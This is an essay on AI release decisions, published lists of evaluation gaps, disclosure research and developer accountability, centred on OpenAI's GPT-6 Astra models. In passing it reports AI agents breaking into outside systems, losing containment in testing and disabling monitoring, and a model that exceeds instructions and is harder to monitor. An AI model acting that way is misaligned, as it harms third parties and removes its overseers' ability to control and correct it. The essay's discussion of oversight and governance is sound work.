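None of OpenAI's three capability areas covers deception or exceeding instructions as such. The company could still have treated the bad results as a failure of safeguards, since it demands a very high standard of alignment from models with Critical cyber abilities. Either way, people had to judge how much worse the results could acceptably be. The case is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes give up a planned launch over poor alignment results, even the day before the company's annual developer event.

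Outsiders know about the cancelled model mostly from OpenAI's own description. A release report normally comes out with a launch, so readers can end up with fewer details about a cancelled model than about a released one. This is a pity, because the test that led to a cancellation is especially useful to other developers. OpenAI could publish a short report on each cancelled model, with the results that led to the decision and the scores of the model it would have replaced.

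OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on these failings. Within two months, by November, it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which, unlike GPT-6 Astra, reached the High level for AI self-improvement. If GPT-6.2 Astra used the same base model, OpenAI had little time to fix a serious problem in a model that was also becoming more capable. Readers of the GPT-6.2 Astra system card should first look for the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 failed and compare all three models on the same version of each test.

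### Whether the committee had a part in these decisions

OpenAI didn't mention the Safety and Security Committee or the internal Safety Advisory Group in its statements of August 7, August 18 and September 1, or in its safety overview of September 3. The closest reference is in its earlier account of the Hugging Face break-in, where the company said it would go over its completed review of the incident with both bodies. That gave the committee a role in examining the incident, but doesn't show whether the committee had any part in the decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra.

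The committee may have asked for the delay, agreed to management's proposal, or only received a briefing. OpenAI's public statements could have been the same in all three cases. The committee's earlier requests for delays became public only because Kolter testified about them at the Musk trial, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that the committee did nothing. The earlier requests are also weak evidence that it acted this time, because they probably came before Astra, given that another OpenAI director testified at the same trial in May.

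Even if the committee did take part, these cases would be an easy test of its power, because management itself wanted to hold back both models. A committee shows its independence when it opposes a launch that management wants, and none of the cases above clearly fits that description. A company can also avoid such a conflict by bypassing the committee, as allegedly happened to the older Deployment Safety Board.

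One published sentence could resolve most of this uncertainty without revealing anything useful to an attacker. For Astra, it might read (with invented dates): "The committee received the full results on August 24 and approved the release on September 2, on condition that advanced cyber features go only to vetted testers."

Commenters on Paul Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* raised two other doubts. One reader suggested that most of the risk comes from training a model and using it internally, before anyone proposes to release it. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since a veto over releases would have come too late to prevent it. The agreement with California lets the committee halt "models or AI systems" only in connection with their release, although its authority to require other safeguards is broader. The second doubt was that a company can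 ignore its own governance rules. OpenAI could ignore this committee, but it would risk a court case with California's attorney general.

### Who should make the decision

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. Part of his argument is specific to OpenAI, whose agents had repeatedly attacked outside organizations. After they got into Australian government medical data, the company took weeks to tell officials. The larger part would apply to any developer. A company earns more by having the best model on the market, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic in response to the cancellation. Even if OpenAI keeps making careful decisions, a rival that is behind may not. Jackson therefore wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

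He also gives reasons to doubt that OpenAI cancelled the model for publicity. He points out that many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers, and that investors have lately reacted badly to news about safety problems. AI companies have gained from talk about how powerful their products are, but a company looking for attention could have got it without scrapping its next flagship model.

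One reader replied that only OpenAI can decide not to release the model, because OpenAI created it. That isn't very convincing, since drug companies also create their products and still need approval to sell them. A better argument for leaving the decision to OpenAI is that it has the best evidence. Its staff saw Astra's results within days and could compare GPT-6.1 with its predecessor on private tests. They also understand the product well enough to judge Jain's trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. An official who has never used the model might ban useful persistence or miss a dangerous form of it.

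This is a strong argument for involving the company, but it gives little reason for letting the company decide alone. Drug regulators also depend on evidence from the manufacturer, and the law requires the manufacturer to hand it over. A government without a right to see the evidence would make poor decisions, however independent it was.

Governments have failings too. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls, a legal tool meant for a different purpose, and customers lost access to two models for 19 days. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still withholding information about its AI testing framework in early November. A secret government process may be no easier for the public to check than a secret committee. Officials can also have conflicts of interest, for instance if their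 own security agencies want to use a model's hacking abilities. The UK institute, one of the most experienced public testers, ran out of time to finish its work on Astra.

A middle course would be to require approval from both the company and the government. Suppose the company's review catches 80% of seriously faulty models and a separate government review catches 50%. Together they would miss 10%, instead of the 20% that the company misses alone. They would also delay more good models by mistake. If the company wrongly holds back 5% of good models and the government 10%, the two together hold back about 14.5%. Because releasing a dangerous model can do so much more harm than delaying a safe one, requiring both approvals looks worthwhile for the few most capable models but not for ordinary updates.

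A government review adds less if it relies on the company's own tests, because both reviews will then tend to miss the same faults. To add the most, the government needs its own testers, access to the model without its safeguards, and enough time to test it. Like a company committee, it should also publish the reasons for its decisions.

Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's committee, wrote that developers can do a lot on their own, including slowing development when necessary. But he thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries.

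Congress has considered a narrower measure. According to a page from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. That ability would be useful in an emergency, but requiring it does not determine who decides whether a model goes on sale.

### If a rival releases first

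Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

The clause has some logic to it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with an attack, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60. Attackers can now use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own figure to 90 would add little harm. It would also spare legitimate users some mistaken refusals. The framework allows such a change only if OpenAI confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment publicly, concludes that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe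 harm, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

But the argument depends on attackers being able to switch easily. The rival's model might be restricted to approved users, as Mythos Preview was, or be worse at the task the attacker needs. The rival might also fix its safeguards a week later, after OpenAI has relaxed its own. If every company adopted the clause, each could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI critic Gary Marcus warned of such a race to the bottom when the clause came out. Other experts praised the updated framework for its clearer risk categories and OpenAI's willingness to publish its reasoning.

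Companies sometimes slow down despite competitive pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, so OpenAI had a reason not to fall behind. Anthropic's confidence is open to question, because Axios reports that it, too, had found evidence of its models breaching real systems during evaluations. OpenAI's August and September statements on Astra don't cite a rival's release as a reason for relaxing any safeguard.

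Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause shows the competitive pressure more clearly. The company acted partly out of concern about what would happen if one developer paused while others carried on. That concern is reasonable, but any company can cite it, since there is nearly always a competitor that hasn't paused.

If management invokes the rival clause, a release committee should ask for the rival model's name, test results comparing the two models' abilities and safeguards, and evidence that attackers can get access to the rival model. It should also set a date on which the old safeguards return unless management makes the case again, because otherwise a rival's temporary lapse could permanently lower OpenAI's standard.

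## Whether publishing the gaps changes trust

A published list of evaluation gaps succeeds if readers rely on the model less where nobody has tested it, even if their overall trust falls. Suppose a company uses Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections, to answer 100 emails a day, 60 in English and 40 in other languages. Heron's developer has tested thoroughly for hijacking only in English. At first, staff let the model send 80% of its replies without checking them. Reading the list could change their habits in two ways:

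| Replies sent without a check | English | Other languages | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before staff read the list | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Afterwards, if they check more where the model is untested | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Afterwards, if they just become warier | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Either way, staff check twice as many replies as before. But in the first case all the extra checks go to emails for which nobody knows the risk, while in the second most go to English emails. A survey that measured only staff's trust in Heron 2 might show the same drop in both cases.

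### Telling users about an AI's flaws

No published experiment appears to have measured what people do after receiving a list of untested risks. In the closest recent studies, participants learn about a known flaw instead.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behavior as reasonable. Some participants saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the chat. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger one added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

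The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The other two lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and trust in its morals by 0.16 to 0.18. These effects are small, since after a drop of 0.18 the average person trusts the chatbot about as much as someone at the 43rd percentile of the group without a label. The chatbot's influence changed even less. People who saw the warnings were about as convinced they had been in the right as people who didn't, and no more willing to repair the relationship.

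The study can't rule out a small benefit, because the confidence intervals for people's belief that they were right extend to a drop of about 0.2, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. The overall result should still worry a developer, because users thought a little less of the AI but relied on it about as much as before.

A list of gaps might work better than a general warning. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that general warnings may fail because people don't think the warning applies to them. A listed gap such as "Not fully tested for hijacking in other languages" plainly applies to a company with Portuguese customers, which can respond with a simple rule for its staff. Flattery is also unusually hard to guard against, because it affects how people see themselves.

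Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, measured how well each participant's trust in an AI matched its actual performance. They asked 418 people in the UK to judge the AI's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Participants first received one of five introductions, one of which explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer. They then saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how well the AI performed.

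Learning about the limitation had small and inconsistent effects. It changed some ratings of individual cases, compared with an introduction that had no examples. But it made no clear difference to trust in the system as a whole once the researchers controlled for factors such as people's general tendency to trust AI. Trust also did not become better placed over the 15 cases. The set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well placed their case-by-case trust was, and the introductions added only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with an AI matters more than information given in advance.

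These figures probably exaggerate the importance of experience. If everyone trusted the AI 70% regardless of what they saw, their trust would be accurate for a set of cases where the AI was right 70% of the time and too high for a set where it was right half the time. The choice of cases would explain a lot of the variation in accuracy even though nobody had learned anything. The cases explained about 6% of the variation in the level of trust, and the introductions another 5%. Both seem to change trust a little, but neither reliably makes it more accurate.

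*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) studied short AI labels that resemble the energy ratings on appliances. Participants found the labels accessible and useful, but technical terms and unclear measures were an obstacle. The researchers recruited through social media, so they probably attracted people who already liked the idea.

A direct test of a gap list wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give Heron's list to half of a group of office workers and a report without the list to the other half, have everyone handle the same 100 emails, and count the replies they check in each language. Until someone does this, a developer has little basis for claiming that its list makes customers safer.

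### Numbers and vague caveats

Developers may worry that people will trust them less if they admit gaps in their testing. The best evidence on this comes from research on official statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement. The difference between the first two averages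 could be due to chance.

Combining the four online experiments gives these changes in trust, in standard deviations:

| | Range | Vague statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Van der Bles and colleagues ran their fifth experiment on the live BBC News website, with 1,531 readers of an article about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Readers who also saw the range (3.7% to 4.1%) thought the figure less certain, but the researchers found no loss of trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

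This suggests that a vague sentence like "our evaluations have limitations" is a poor choice for a release report, because it probably reduces trust more than a number would and gives the reader nothing to act on. Heron's "no failures in 500 independent runs; 95% upper bound 0.6%" is much better. An untested risk has no range to report, so its entry is closer to the vague sentence and may reduce trust more than a numerical entry would. The writer can at least specify the untested condition, the interim safeguard and the test date.

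In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range didn't significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers without context might react much the same to a list of three gaps as to a list of thirty, which is a good reason to rate each gap's importance.

People's views on immigration didn't change how they responded to uncertainty about migration figures, which is encouraging because AI is also a divisive subject. But the participants were judging official statistics, and people may be less forgiving of uncertainty from a company with a product to sell.

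### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure can also change the behavior of the person who discloses. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied advisers with a conflict of interest and found that people who knew about the conflict generally didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased, because advisers felt permitted to exaggerate and had a strategic reason to do so.

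For example, suppose an adviser who doesn't disclose a conflict of interest overstates a value by $10. After disclosing it, the adviser overstates the value by $20, and the client subtracts $5 to be safe. The client's estimate is now off by $15 instead of $10, even though the client knows about the conflict.

The same researchers examined both mechanisms again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Later experiments have produced conflicting results about how serious the problem is. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker write that some of these experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. They are skeptical of the more positive results because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

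Publishing a list of gaps differs from disclosing a conflict of interest, and a developer has less reason to exaggerate its own ignorance. The greater danger is that publishing a gap makes the developer feel permitted to leave it untested. A manager who has published "not tested for loss of control on tasks over an hour" may feel that customers have accepted the risk, and put off the test. Test dates and interim safeguards make this harder. A release committee can also track whether the number of important gaps at launch rises after the company starts publishing them. A rise might only mean that staff are looking harder for gaps, so the committee should ask how many the company already knew about when it chose the launch date.

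### What readers make of silence

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that a company with good news will disclose it, so readers should treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five developers have left 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the serious risks in their models untested. Customers know these figures but not which developer each belongs to. If all five say nothing, customers assume the average, 30%, for each. The developer with 10% can do better by publishing its list of untested risks. The average for the silent four is then 35%, so the developer with 20% publishes too. That raises the average to 40%, and the developer with 30% also publishes. Customers would now assume 45% for the remaining two, so the developer with 40% publishes. Only the developer with 50% is still silent, and customers can infer its figure.

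The argument depends on customers thinking this way, and many people don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be more lenient, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback.

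In the example, suppose customers assume 30% for any silent developer, no matter how many others have published. Then only the developers with 10% and 20% gain by publishing. The three silent ones average 40%, so customers underestimate their gaps by ten points on average. The developer with the largest gaps benefits most.

The finding about feedback is a problem for AI because customers rarely learn what a missing test would have shown. Developers can provide some feedback by running the tests they listed as not done and publishing the results, good or bad. A column on VoxEU argues that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". One way to do that would be a standard table that every developer fills in, where a blank cell would be easy to see.

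A standard table would also help with a weakness in the theory, which assumes that readers can verify what a company discloses. Readers can easily believe a company that says it did not test for chemical weapons risks, because no company gains by inventing such a gap, but it is much harder for them to check that a list of gaps is complete. A developer that lists three gaps may have tested thoroughly or may barely have looked for gaps, and readers could wrongly prefer it to a careful rival that lists ten.

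Publishing a list can also harm a developer. If the harm to each of the five developers equals that of seven points of untested risk, the one with 40% stays silent, because it would gain only five points. Customers may not know how large the harm is. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that when only a company knows its cost of disclosing, this uncertainty can lead it to disclose unfavorable news systematically. Readers of an AI release report face similar uncertainty, so they can't always tell whether a developer left out a detail because it was embarrassing or because it would have helped attackers.

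Disclosure may also speed up rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous ability. A warning would help defenders prepare, but it would also hint at the developer's progress and might lead a competitor to invest sooner. In the model, more advanced developers have more to lose from this and withhold warnings more often. Paying developers to report produces more warnings, but also makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. Adding a confidential channel can reduce that effect.

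Ding's model isn't based on data, and it fits some disclosures better than others. OpenAI's August warning that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities gave competitors some information about the company's progress. They would learn almost nothing from an entry like "we ran out of time to test other languages," so fear of rivals is a weak excuse for leaving most gaps off the list.

Most people who publish models don't seem to fear that readers will hold omissions against them. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports on a manual inspection of 500 model cards on Hugging Face, of which 96% lacked information on bias, risks and limitations and 99% didn't specify unsuitable uses. Popular models may be better documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on at least one of intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards, though it only checked for keywords. Missing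 information may also be only weak evidence of a bad model. Among the 500 models, those with fuller documentation tended to perform slightly better, but some well-documented models did poorly.

### Who reads a release report

There are no good public figures on how many people read release reports, but ordinary users probably seldom open them because they are long. If publishing the gaps affects trust much, it probably does so through people who read the reports for work, such as journalists, business customers and regulators.

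People who review release reports for others choose what to pass on. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the system card section by section but focuses on what is new and important, and tries to skip whatever looks as expected. This is useful to his readers, but a gap that appears in the same words in every report may soon stop getting attention, even if it becomes more dangerous as the models improve. A developer can help by marking which gaps are new and which have become more serious since the last model.

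Business customers can act on a gap most directly, because they decide which tools a model can use and which of its actions need a person's approval. Regulators can demand the missing test if they have the legal power to do so. The public may discount a company's account of itself whether or not it lists the gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation to both companies' own assessments and direct government testing.

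### How the press received Astra's admissions

OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra is a useful case because the company admitted on launch day that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The articles below are a small, unsystematic selection from the following days.

Several headlines were harsh. Axios ran *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), which ends by calling AI "sneakier". The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) adds that the company "releases it anyway". eWeek published *GPT-6 Astra: Why OpenAI's New Model Is So Controversial* (Gonzales, 2026).

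The articles themselves were often fairer. Mills reports OpenAI's position that Astra doesn't hide its reasoning and that the company didn't deliberately make the model write less of it down. Gonzales includes OpenAI's caveats about the tests and its finding that Astra respects restrictions better than its predecessor. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the rating and the decline in monitorability neutrally. Lü (2026), writing for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Astra has become both safer and harder to monitor.

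Gonzales also tells business customers that if they can't depend on the model's written reasoning, they may need their own logs, access controls, isolated environments and human approvals. A developer should want this effect, because Gonzales's readers learn where to add checks instead of only learning to distrust Astra.

OpenAI got some credit for its candor. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *GPT-6 Astra Crosses a New Capability Threshold* (2026) calls the admission "candid and creditable" and notes that OpenAI disclosed facts against its own interest. It then argues that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own model, and promotes the institute's proposed registry of AI capabilities. The subtitle of *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (Newton, 2026) calls AI companies "lousy messengers" on safety but says it would be foolish to ignore them. Later that month, Jackson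 gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit", but for cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is a much bigger sacrifice for a company than an admission.

OpenAI's candor brought it some alarming headlines and some respect from people who read closely. It is hard to tell whether the headlines were a punishment for disclosing the problem. A model that is harder to monitor is alarming however the public finds out, and the coverage might have been worse if an outside researcher had found the problem first. Forlini's story about Astra's unannounced score changes shows that silence can produce bad headlines too. The commercial risk is that a rival with the same problem says nothing, nobody finds out, and only the company that disclosed it gets called unknowable.

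This coverage is also better evidence about the effects of admitting bad results than about the effects of admitting gaps. Mills, Gonzales, Lü and the Dukakis Institute all discuss the decline in monitorability, which OpenAI included in its short safety overview. None of them mentions the UK AI Security Institute's unfinished tests or Apollo Research's three days, both of which the overview left out.

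## Whether publishing the gaps makes developers accountable

Accountability usually means something stricter than bad headlines, which can embarrass a developer but don't oblige it to answer. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a much-cited 2007 paper, the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens defined it as a relationship in which a person or organization has to explain and justify its conduct to a particular body. That body can ask questions and pass judgment, and the person or organization may face consequences. Bovens didn't think openness alone was enough, because nobody in particular has to examine information just because it is public.

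Under this definition, a published list of evaluation gaps is part of the explanation. Whether the list has any consequences depends on who reads it and what they can make the developer do.

### From a gap to a consequence

In its list for Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections, the developer admitted that nobody had tested the model for manipulation and promised a test by July 14. Suppose that date passes without a result and Heron 2 stays on sale. When a journalist asks why there is no result, the developer replies that the work is taking longer than expected. She can publish that reply but can't demand to see the test plan. An official in California can demand documents, but then has to find a rule that the developer broke. No state law required the test, and missing the date doesn't make the original statement false, because the date was an honest plan when the developer published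 it.

The outsiders in this example lack both a standard to judge the developer by and the power to order the test. Some bodies are better placed:

| Body | Can it make the developer answer? | What can it do about a bad answer? | Can it get the test run or the release held? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Journalists and watchdog groups | No | Publish criticism | No |
| Customers | Only if their contract allows it | Stop buying, or sue | Only if their contract allows it |
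| California's attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Sue for penalties | Only by persuading a judge to order it |
| European Commission | Yes | Fine the developer | Yes, it can test the model itself and restrict sales in the EU |
| A release committee like OpenAI's | Yes | Attach conditions to the release | Yes, before the release |

A developer could fix much of this by adding one sentence to its safety framework, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If Heron promised in its framework to run every test on the list by its date, or to publish within ten days the reason it hadn't, the attorney general could enforce that promise. But no law requires a developer to make such a promise, and a developer that made one could later remove it, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

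### Fines and lawsuits

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, puts the maximum penalty under California's law, SB 53, at $1 million per violation, scaled by severity. In the earlier committee example, a two-week delay cost the company $28 million. A developer that broke its framework to avoid that delay and paid the maximum penalty for one violation would still be $27 million better off. The penalty becomes an effective deterrent only if a court counts many violations or the case drives customers away.

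European fines are much larger. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, which is useful when it asks what the developer didn't test.

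A developer that announces it has "assessed chemical and biological risks" after testing only biology would be more likely to violate SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements than one that never mentions chemistry. US securities law makes a similar distinction. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under the main antifraud rule, only over omissions that make another statement misleading. The rules are stricter for documents that accompany a sale of new shares, where a company can be liable for leaving out facts it had a duty to include. This could soon matter to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to go public in 2026.

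Users can sue too. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026) includes claims of failure to warn and negligent undertaking, which roughly means taking on a protective task and doing it carelessly. In such a case, the developer could cite a gap list as a warning to the user, and the user could cite it as evidence that the developer knew about the danger and sold the product anyway. Missing a published test date might also look like negligent undertaking, so company lawyers have a reason to advise against publishing dates.

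### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a developer had broken SB 53 concerned an ability that OpenAI said it couldn't test well. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High for cybersecurity. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken its own Preparedness Framework, and therefore the law. The group argued that a High rating required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

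OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied because, in its view, the framework required those safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. But in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and used other tests as proxies. It also calls the framework's wording ambiguous and promises to clarify it. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. The dispute was therefore almost entirely about whether the framework required the safeguards.

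The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found the wording unambiguous. An earlier forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and didn't mention autonomy in that passage.

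The critics seem to have the better argument. OpenAI applied safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule out that the model was High for cybersecurity. Yet in the same document, it treated the lack of evidence about long-range autonomy, which it couldn't properly measure, as a reason not to require safeguards. OpenAI also decided what its rule meant in the document that applied it, which leaves outsiders with little to enforce.

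No penalty or ruling on the allegation is publicly known. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. OpenAI had said in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, that it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign each risk a tier from one to three. According to Forlini, the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. OpenAI may have assigned them internally. The Midas Project also found no assessment of loss of control, although Astra's card does cover related subjects such as misaligned behavior. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

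The September complaint is easier to judge than the February one. OpenAI had made a specific promise, so any reader can search the system card for a tier and see that it is missing.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the incident and broader monitoring of whether the AI industry complies with California law.

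The front page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its containment was inadequate. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

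The case shows how hard the questioning step can be, even for an official with subpoena power. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint also describes the company's answers as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will keep sharing information. No court has yet decided who is right.

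Developers will also notice that Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. According to Boone, Bonta cited the company's report that agents had disabled monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The suit also attacks OpenAI for withholding information, so publishing less also has legal risks, although a cautious lawyer could conclude from these citations that the company should have published less.

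The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Such suits can punish a developer after people have been hurt, but they are a slow way to get a missing test done.

### Compulsory disclosure in medicine

Medicine offers better evidence on what happens when companies can no longer easily hide results. US drug companies have to give the FDA the trials behind an application, but for decades they could choose which ones to publish in journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), by the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's records with the journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients.

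The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Companies left 22 of these unpublished and published 11 in a way that the researchers thought made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' average benefit over placebo looked about a third larger in the journals, at 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31.

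The rules then became stricter. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that hadn't been registered in advance, and a 2007 US law required companies to register many trials and post their results. In 2022, Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013:

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
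| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Average benefit in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Average benefit in FDA records | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Exaggeration | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Accurate reporting of bad results roughly quadrupled, and the exaggeration halved. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the rules caused the change. The second group had only 15 negative trials, all for one class of drug. Some of the companies were different, and the scandal over the earlier trials, including Turner's paper, put pressure on everyone. There was no comparison group of companies unaffected by the new rules. Eight of the 15 negative trials were still not reported accurately in a journal, so the rules were far from enough.

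Trial registration resembles a dated list of gaps, because outsiders can use either one to learn which results to expect and notice if they never appear. But the comparison has two weaknesses. First, Turner could measure what was missing because the FDA held a fuller record, while no American agency has a complete record of an AI developer's tests. Second, registration exposes studies that a company ran and hid, but does much less about studies that nobody started, which are the more common kind of evaluation gap.

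### Pressure on the people who know

A gap list also depends on employees who are willing to write down what they didn't test. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who dispute the company's reason. OpenAI said the firings were over a "breach of trust" involving sensitive information and were unrelated to safety concerns. The three accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job.

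Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, such as the details of its safeguards, and an employee with good intentions can mishandle them. Either way, engineers who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator's report will have gaps that nobody lists.

California's law bars developers from punishing employees who work on the most serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. A developer could offer wider protection by stating in its contract with each evaluator that its staff may answer any of the evaluator's questions about the tests, with a short list of exceptions.

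David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, resigned at about the same time. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarizes an essay he published in The Atlantic on October 3. Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He thinks OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without taking enough care, and that advanced AI needs precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

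OpenAI's reply is partly true, since it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier. But holding back one model doesn't show that staff had enough time to test the others. Robinson's account deserves weight because he saw the process from the inside 12 times, though it is one person's judgment. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he considers new regulations and laws insufficient without a change of culture and new science, which implies that a better reporting rule would not solve the problem on its own.

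### Whether the list becomes a shield

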